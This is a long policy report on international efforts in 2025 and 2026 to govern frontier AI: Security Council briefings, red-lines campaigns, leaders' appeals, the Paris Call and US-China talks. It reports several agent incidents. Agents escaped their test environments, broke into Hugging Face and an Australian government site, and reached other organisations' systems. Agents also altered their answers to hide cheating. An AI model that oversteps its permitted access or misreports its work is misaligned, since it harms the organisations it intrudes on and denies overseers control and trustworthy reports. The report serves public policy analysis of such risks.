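The American position had reversed since Blinken's meeting. The US delegate said his government would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endangered progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. China called for consensus on global governance. France wanted AI to serve peace and the common good, and David Lammy, for Britain, said the only way forward was "resilience". Russia spoke about jobs and the digital divide, and again asked how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate.

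### Why the Council has adopted so little

According to Security Council Report, by March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right. Switzerland drafted this text, an October 2024 presidential statement, which required the agreement of all 15 members. In it, members promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. An early draft applied that promise to peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention, but one member had the passage removed.

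Estonia had given up on a similar statement about cybersecurity in 2021. Members disagreed about how international law applies to states' behaviour online, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with negotiations in the General Assembly.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term on the Council, Slovenia issued a statement on AI that only France, Denmark and Greece joined. The four countries promised to "remain seized" of AI's implications for peace, meaning they would keep following the subject. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the statement useful because it kept the subject open without taking a position on who should govern AI. The statement also showed how little support there was, since France was the only permanent member to sign.

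Security Council members can disagree over even a passing reference to technology. They were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September 2026 after talks that were reportedly tense, partly because of new wording on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). All five permanent members regard terrorism as the Council's business, but they do not say the same of frontier AI.

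### The agent incidents of 2026

Earlier briefers had mostly described what AI might do, but by September 2026 there were cases to discuss. In May, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a public collection of reusable software. In June, one of the company's agents got into an Australian government health statistics website and reached non-public material.

The largest known incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had left their test environments. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

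These incidents are evidence that developers could not reliably contain the systems they were testing. They are much weaker evidence about extinction or permanent loss of control, because people regained control each time.

The incidents also made loss of control a diplomatic problem. An American company's agents had entered a system belonging to Australia, a close American ally, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters about it in New York while the Council was meeting. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face, another American company, had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. So restrictions meant to stop attackers had hindered the victim and helped a Chinese developer's reputation.

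The UN's Scientific Panel had just published its brief on the Hugging Face attack. In the same week, the US treasury secretary said that the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

### What the briefers asked for on 23 September

France chose the theme of AI and international security, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibilities because it was making dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

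Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reported that day that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to speak. Neither was among the four briefers named in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Their absence left the Council without a developer from China, one of the two countries that matter most.

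**Yoshua Bengio** was blunter than he had been a year earlier. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said, and described agents that had escaped containment and changed their answers to hide cheating. He asked for:

- a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them
- international agreements that promote AI designed to be safe from the start
- licensing of frontier AI

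Bengio acknowledged the suspicion that companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying, "The race is not a law of nature." He is right that each company could slow down, but its rivals might not follow. That is a reason for the licensing he wants, which would apply to every company in a country at once.

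Sam Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". He asked for international standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, quick reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to warn each other about new weaknesses.

He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This resembles OpenAI's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not reduce. The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not appear to have met that standard.

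**Dario Amodei** told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He proposed three kinds of cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter for global security

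Amodei's first proposal would be the easiest to agree on and would change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means. But it has no system for checking compliance, so his second proposal deals with the bigger gap.

Clément Delangue wanted a rule requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. These would let outsiders work out how an incident happened, but could also reveal methods that other attackers might copy. A workable rule would probably have to delay some disclosures or limit who could see them.

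Delangue was the least alarmed of the four about powerful AI as such. He thought the biggest danger was its unequal distribution, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He recommended more open-source AI and warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, used such imagery when he compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

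Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue disagreed about how dangerous AI is and who should control it, but all of them wanted companies to disclose more about incidents. Reporting incidents is also less intrusive than licensing, so it is the request governments are most likely to grant.

### How the permanent members answered

| Country | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN, and AI should advance no faster than people's ability to assess and control its risks |
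| United Kingdom | Companies must be more transparent, and the G20 should work towards one set of global safety standards |
| United States | Worries about control do not justify a pause or new global governance |
| China | Governance should be shared, with equal weight for development and security, and countries should promote open-source models |
| Russia | Each state should decide for itself how people keep control of AI |

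Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were telling governments that preventing disaster could not be left to them. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which suggests that Britain did not expect the Council to produce the standards.

Speaking for the United States, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepted international dialogue about AI but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His tone was a little milder than in the American speech a year earlier, since he treated concern about control as something to answer. He also offered to share AI's benefits with allies and partners. American policy had not changed, as Trump's speech to the General Assembly the day before had shown.

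The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasted the American refusal with China's call for shared global governance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Ambassador Fu Cong said every country should be free to choose its AI technology and opposed a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced others to take sides. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and the United States was the obvious target. He proposed open-source models as the remedy, which suits Chinese companies but is hard to reconcile with the briefers' fears about misuse.

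Russia's delegate agreed that people must keep control of AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he insisted that each state set its own controls, and that any international dialogue be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments. Limiting the dialogue to governments would leave little room for company executives like the three who had just spoken. Requiring consensus would give every state a veto like the one Russia has in the Council.

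The United States and Russia gave different reasons, but neither would accept an outside authority over its own AI, and either could veto a resolution that created one. China's support for global governance is untested, because no draft has required China to open its own developers to foreign inspection.

Some elected members wanted faster action. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned against letting "today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe". No resolution or presidential statement appears to have followed the meeting.

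### Is the Council a fit forum?

France's case for using the Council is strongest on biological weapons and major cyberattacks, which can cross borders quickly and kill many people. The Council can meet within hours and impose duties on every state. It can also consider a model's civilian and military uses together, which the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot.

Security Council Report also argues that the Council should examine the risks of a technology early, because they may become obvious only after people use it widely, when they are harder to contain. The organisation recommends an informal expert group on technology to advise members between meetings. Unlike a new formal body, such a group would not need the agreement of all five permanent members.

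Russia's objection that specialists should handle the subject elsewhere is partly self-serving, since specialist discussions can last for years without binding anyone. But the Council does lack expertise, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (September 2026) lists among five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. Another gap is that members have not worked out when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39, a finding the Council must make before it can impose sanctions.

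The Center also argues that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be attributed to them. The Hugging Face attack shows that attribution is only part of the difficulty. Everyone knew that the agents responsible were OpenAI's, but no government had ordered the attack and the company had not intended it. Sanctions are poorly suited to an accident at a private laboratory, and the United States would veto any against OpenAI.

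Countries can still bring incidents to the Council. Georgia got members to discuss a cyberattack in 2020, and Lebanon obtained a formal meeting in 2024 after communication devices exploded across the country. Australia does not appear to have asked for a meeting about its database. A small intrusion by an ally's company was too minor to justify one, but a government that suffered serious damage might ask.

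Another concern is the Council's permanent membership, which the Stimson Center points out still reflects the world of 1945. Most countries that would have to obey a Council rule on AI would have no vote on it. In the 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". A binding rule written by five permanent members, all nuclear powers, and ten temporary ones would do little to calm that fear.

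The Council is therefore a poor place to design general rules for AI, and its permanent members' disagreements make it unlikely to do so. It would be more useful if the United States and China first agreed on something narrow, such as reporting serious incidents, because a resolution could then require every other country to do the same. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, as saying that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

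## The appeals for binding limits on frontier AI

Between September 2025 and September 2026, four groups publicly appealed for firmer limits on frontier AI than the summits had produced. Scientists and former politicians wanted governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit. A much larger group wanted a ban on superintelligence. Staff of the AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. Then the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked for less than the scientists had, and neither the United States nor China joined them.

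### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit called The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the first appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, around the opening of the General Assembly's session in September 2025. The *Global Call* urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". It would hold all developers of advanced AI to shared thresholds, whereas the Seoul commitments let each company set its own.

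More than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at first, and the total later passed 300. The launch press release lists ten Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who now co-chair the UN's Scientific Panel, also signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but it has still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

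The call does not use the word "extinction", even though its signatories include the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. The organisers probably left the word out to keep their coalition broad. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and a government can oppose AI control of nuclear weapons without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. The call also mentions mass unemployment, disinformation and the manipulation of children. Those subjects matter to signatories such as the head of Reporters Without Borders, who might not have joined a campaign about extinction.

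The organisers offer ten examples of possible red lines:

| Subject | What countries would prohibit | Precedent the organisers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Letting AI make launch or other critical command decisions | US-Chinese agreement of 2024 |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | None |
| Surveillance | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation of 2021 |
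| Impersonation | Systems that make users think they are talking to a person | None |
| Children | Sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors | None |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | None |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help develop them | Biological and chemical weapons treaties |
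| Self-replication | Systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Statements by Chinese and American scientists |
| Termination | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

The organisers do not endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. UNESCO's recommendation creates no legal duty, and the American and Chinese leaders gave each other no way to inspect their nuclear command systems. The line on self-improvement would affect AI companies most, since they already use their models to write code and do research. But "explicit human authorization" could mean a manager's approval, in which case the companies would change little.

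In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This overlap is useful for choosing where to start, although people who attend a workshop on red lines probably agree with each other more than their governments do. The organisers also list JD Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

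### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, published a shorter and more radical statement. Superintelligence here means AI that would far outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks, and has nothing to do with the Trump administration's later use of the term for AI in general. The signatories called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it:

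- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

Over 50,000 people had signed the letter when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the American left and right, such as Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

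The 2023 pause would have lasted at least six months and then ended unless somebody extended it. This ban would continue until both conditions were met, so developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before they built it. The experts on the International AI Safety Report still disagree about whether loss of control is even plausible, which suggests that scientific consensus is a long way off. The second condition, public buy-in, is harder to apply because the signatories did not specify whether a poll or a vote in parliament would count, or whether the public of one country could decide for the rest.

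A government that adopted the ban would also need to tell whether a model would be superintelligent before anyone built it. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so a workable law would have to stop them earlier, at a limit inspectors could measure.

### What company staff asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

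The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down or any government to set a limit, and they gave no deadline. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

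The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed. So did Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

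OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' statement as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that Sam Altman had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development. The companies' involvement probably explains why the request was so modest. It also makes the statement more significant, because the companies were admitting that they could not solve the problem alone.

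The signatories' published comments show how little they had settled. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports several of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

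The Hugging Face break-in had just shown how a company's own limit can fail. The red lines organisers cite OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed the models in the break-in may have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. The company deactivated the more capable of the two models and restricted researchers' access to it. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise, because only OpenAI judges when the promise applies.

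In early September, the lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that such coordination was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. The framework would not depend on Washington's diplomacy, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the developers might still need the federal government's approval.

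### The leaders' call of September 2026

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, published their appeal on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with the recent incidents, in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders insist that AI remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and then make three requests:

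- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with qualified evaluators getting enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
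- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The 20 countries at the launch were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Half of them were not original signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

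Counts of the signatories differ because the call stayed open and because there were more names than countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, lists 22 leaders from 20 countries; Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and the 22 include von der Leyen. The Dutch government published the call a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories.

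In their first request, the leaders call for "mandatory" testing, but they address it to companies and do not promise laws that would make the testing compulsory. They also ask only for testing before release. OpenAI told reporters that the more capable model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. A rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered that model, even though the break-in was one of the events that prompted such appeals.

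The proposed institution is the most ambitious part, since no summit declaration had suggested a body that could verify what developers do. Yet the leaders only want states to "explore" it, and its stated role when a threshold is reached is to call a meeting. They do not say who would set the thresholds or whether a developer would have to stop while governments talked.

The call does not list any prohibitions. Governments have taken up the scientists' demands for independent checks and an international body, but not the red lines.

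### The Paris Call and the end-of-2026 deadline

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, and they agreed on the Paris Call. The participants cite the leaders' September appeal as part of the groundwork, although France had not signed that appeal.

This time companies signed as well. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list that the Government of the Netherlands published a day later adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions without signing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and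 China did not sign either.

The Paris Call is more detailed than the leaders' call about what happens inside a company. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which would include research prototypes. This is also the closest that companies and governments have jointly come to the red line on termination, one of the ten. But the developers promise to have a shutdown mechanism, whereas the red line would prohibit any system that people could not shut down.

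The participants also plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of non-sensitive test results, and a shared way of classifying incidents. Policymakers promise secure channels for whistleblowers. They recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

Other passages allow wide discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. CeSIA, which manages the red lines campaign with The Future Society, complained that the Paris Call was too weak, as the signatories had agreed on no shared limits for risk.

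The campaign's organisers had suggested a series of steps towards their deadline, and governments missed most of them:

| Suggested step | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | It published one on AI agents and misalignment |
| States endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit | The declaration there named no specific danger |
| The Geneva Dialogue defines red lines in an outcome document | The co-chairs wrote a summary in their own name |
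| By the end of 2026, the General Assembly invites negotiations, or willing states launch talks on a treaty | Neither appears to have happened by early December |

The September call resembles the coalition of willing states in the last step, but its signatories did not open negotiations. The deadline was optimistic, since even the Council of Europe's much looser treaty took two years to draft.

### Vague wording

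Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the red lines campaign for not specifying the lines. The organisers reply that experts and diplomats in each field should define them, and point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026. This is a sensible way to begin, since specialists in chemical weapons know which kinds of help from AI would matter, but it is a poor excuse for having no draft text at the deadline.

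Nolan also called the company staff's statement "slightly vague". The staff may have been cautious about Washington, which had just restricted several of their companies' models. In both cases the vagueness helped win signatures, including from people who would disagree with one another about any actual limit.

### Could anyone check?

The red lines organisers propose an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would develop standard audits and verify that systems from any country comply. National regulators would license advanced AI and punish violations. A treaty would keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules.

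AI models are harder to track than nuclear material, which is rare and hard to hide, because a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few disks. The data centres where companies train large models are probably the easiest things to inspect, because they need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty under which developers who exceed a threshold of computing power would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

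A computing threshold is useful because inspectors can estimate how much computing a model's training will take before the model exists. It becomes less useful over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The institutes would need far more authority than they have, and their network would need to include China.

The red lines organisers think the network is "well-positioned" to help with verification. That is optimistic, because its members are still working out how to get consistent results from the same test. An inspector could be more confident that a data centre was idle than that a finished model would never try to copy itself.

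Verification has at least reached the official agenda. The Paris Call, as published by the Dutch government and the Élysée, lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, although the Canadian copy omits the word from that passage.

### Competition and the missing powers

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would hand China the lead. The company staff agree that nobody should be expected to slow down alone, but conclude that countries need a way to slow down together. Some experts told Nolan that the answer was an arrangement like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification.

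The red lines organisers reply that rivals have made such agreements before. Governments negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. But the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme despite joining the latter convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

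The organisers also cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which many countries adopted without the largest military powers. This precedent is less useful for AI. Each country that gave up landmines reduced the danger on its own land, but if Norway or Kenya restricted its own developers, that would do little to reduce the danger from a model built in California.

The coalition has some power as a market, because American companies want to sell to Europe, where the AI Act already applies to them. The European Commission could therefore enforce part of what von der Leyen signed without waiting for the United States or China, but it has no such power over a model that a Chinese company keeps in China.

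The companies' attitude has changed more than that of the American government. When the red lines campaign launched, Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had consistently resisted outside oversight and preferred non-binding promises. A year later Altman asked the Security Council for international standards, and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. That call is also non-binding, so the company has yet to face the harder choice of whether to accept binding limits.

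### Who would control the limits

An institution able to stop the most powerful AI projects would be powerful itself. Governments could use its inspections to learn a competitor's secrets, and an authoritarian state might use its monitoring of computers against its own citizens. Achiam's worry about sprawling governance is a milder version of this. The red lines organisers want an independent body that answers to all the parties to a treaty, but its independence would be hard to protect if most of the expertise and computing power still came from two countries.

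The old suspicion that leading companies want rules that keep them ahead applies better to licensing than to a cap on the most advanced models. Licences cost money and could keep new firms out. A cap would hold back the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have more to lose from it than a smaller rival.

Without limits, power may become concentrated anyway, since a few companies already control the best models. The leaders of the September call asked that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Oversight and access are hardest to reconcile for open models, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, using a technique called abliteration. The developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledge this danger but want to preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation.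 They have not agreed on which models would be too dangerous to publish.

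## The rival US and Chinese initiatives of 2026 and the channel between them

The United States and China did not join the leaders' call of September 2026, but each had its own plans for international cooperation on AI. In July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on using AI in science. Neither document has much to do with catastrophic risk. The two countries came closer to that subject in September, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

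### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. No country formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the eve of the next conference. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, and counts ten African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th, so the founders include neither the United States nor any western European country.

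China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that under the agreement the organisation will be independent, intergovernmental and guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. Its functions are to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China's foreign ministry described the proposal as a response to the hopes of the Global South, meant to spread AI's benefits and narrow the divide between countries. China had pursued the same aims in its 2024 General Assembly resolution and will now have an institution for them.

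The members seem to have taken on few duties. China Daily's summary lists principles and aims but no obligation to test models, report incidents or restrain developers. Agreements that found an international organisation usually oblige members mainly to run it, for example by paying contributions and attending meetings. States normally also have to ratify such agreements, so signing alone probably commits the 29 to very little.

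The summary does not mention catastrophe or loss of control either. The Chinese government does address loss of control in its national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025. It may have left the subject out of the Shanghai organisation's stated aims because the countries it wants to attract care more about access to AI.

António Guterres attended the signing, nine days after the UN's own Dialogue in Geneva ended. His presence suggests the UN did not regard the new body as a competitor, though both will want the attention of the same small ministries.

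### The Kyoto Vision

The American initiative, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, is a declaration and creates no organisation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, led the work on it, and the United States and 16 other countries endorsed it at an annual science forum in Japan in early October. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the other 16: Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

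The declaration covers three areas:

- **Institutions.** Countries back a wider range of ways to fund research, including long awards, rapid grants and prizes. They also welcome metascience, the study of how science itself works.
- **AI in research.** Countries promise researchers better access to AI tools, data, computing power and experimental facilities.
- **Talent.** Countries commit to finding and funding promising students and early-career researchers, and call for more hands-on training.

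IANS's account, which draws on the White House's, mentions no risks. That omission matters little for most of the declaration, since a grant scheme doesn't need to discuss catastrophic risk. But the White House said the declaration also recognises an opportunity for "autonomous experimentation at scale", in which AI systems plan and run laboratory work. A novice who gets a plan for a biological weapon from an AI model still lacks laboratory skill, and an automated laboratory could supply some of it. A declaration that promotes such laboratories would have been a natural place to call for safeguards.

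Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the leaders' call for control of frontier AI two weeks earlier, so they evidently did not see the Kyoto Vision as a rejection of safety rules. The Vision also appealed to Washington because Kratsios had just argued against global governance of AI at the Security Council, and in Kyoto he got 16 governments to cooperate without it.

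### How the two governments came to talk

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. One explanation, from Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, is that Beijing seemed to want the talks mainly to steady the wider relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

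That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks on AI then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another round of talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

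Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators later said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after the signing in Shanghai. The timing weakens this account, since the leaders had agreed to talk two months before the signing. The summer's incidents better explain the urgency.

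Both countries also signed a G20 text on emerging technologies, the Carolina Principles, shortly before their September talks. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety* cites this as a sign of some common ground.

Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The two teams ended up discussing AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). This made the meeting easier to arrange but tied AI to a dispute over tariffs.

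### What they agreed in September

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The passages match almost clause by clause, so officials had probably negotiated the wording.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
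| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to the White House, as reported in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". The Chinese statement and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "AI". The disagreement is trivial but slightly discouraging, because vocabulary was the easiest part of the agreement to carry out.

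Neither government's passage on AI mentions weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. It appeared a few hours before the White House released its statement, but the description still fits because the two governments issued short parallel passages and no joint text.

The leaders had also arrived with opposite public positions. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) summed up the meeting as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. But both governments had recently dismissed the strongest warnings about AI. Trump had called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, and Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei of spreading fear to help America win it. The two governments still agreed that they needed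 a way to warn each other.

China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating if one occurs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two arrangements may need to work together, because an AI system that breaks into a foreign network can look like a military attack.

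### What nobody has defined

For the channel to work, someone has to notice an incident, a government has to decide it is serious enough to report, an official has to send the warning to a particular office abroad, and the people there have to know what to do with it. The governments have not publicly settled any of these steps.

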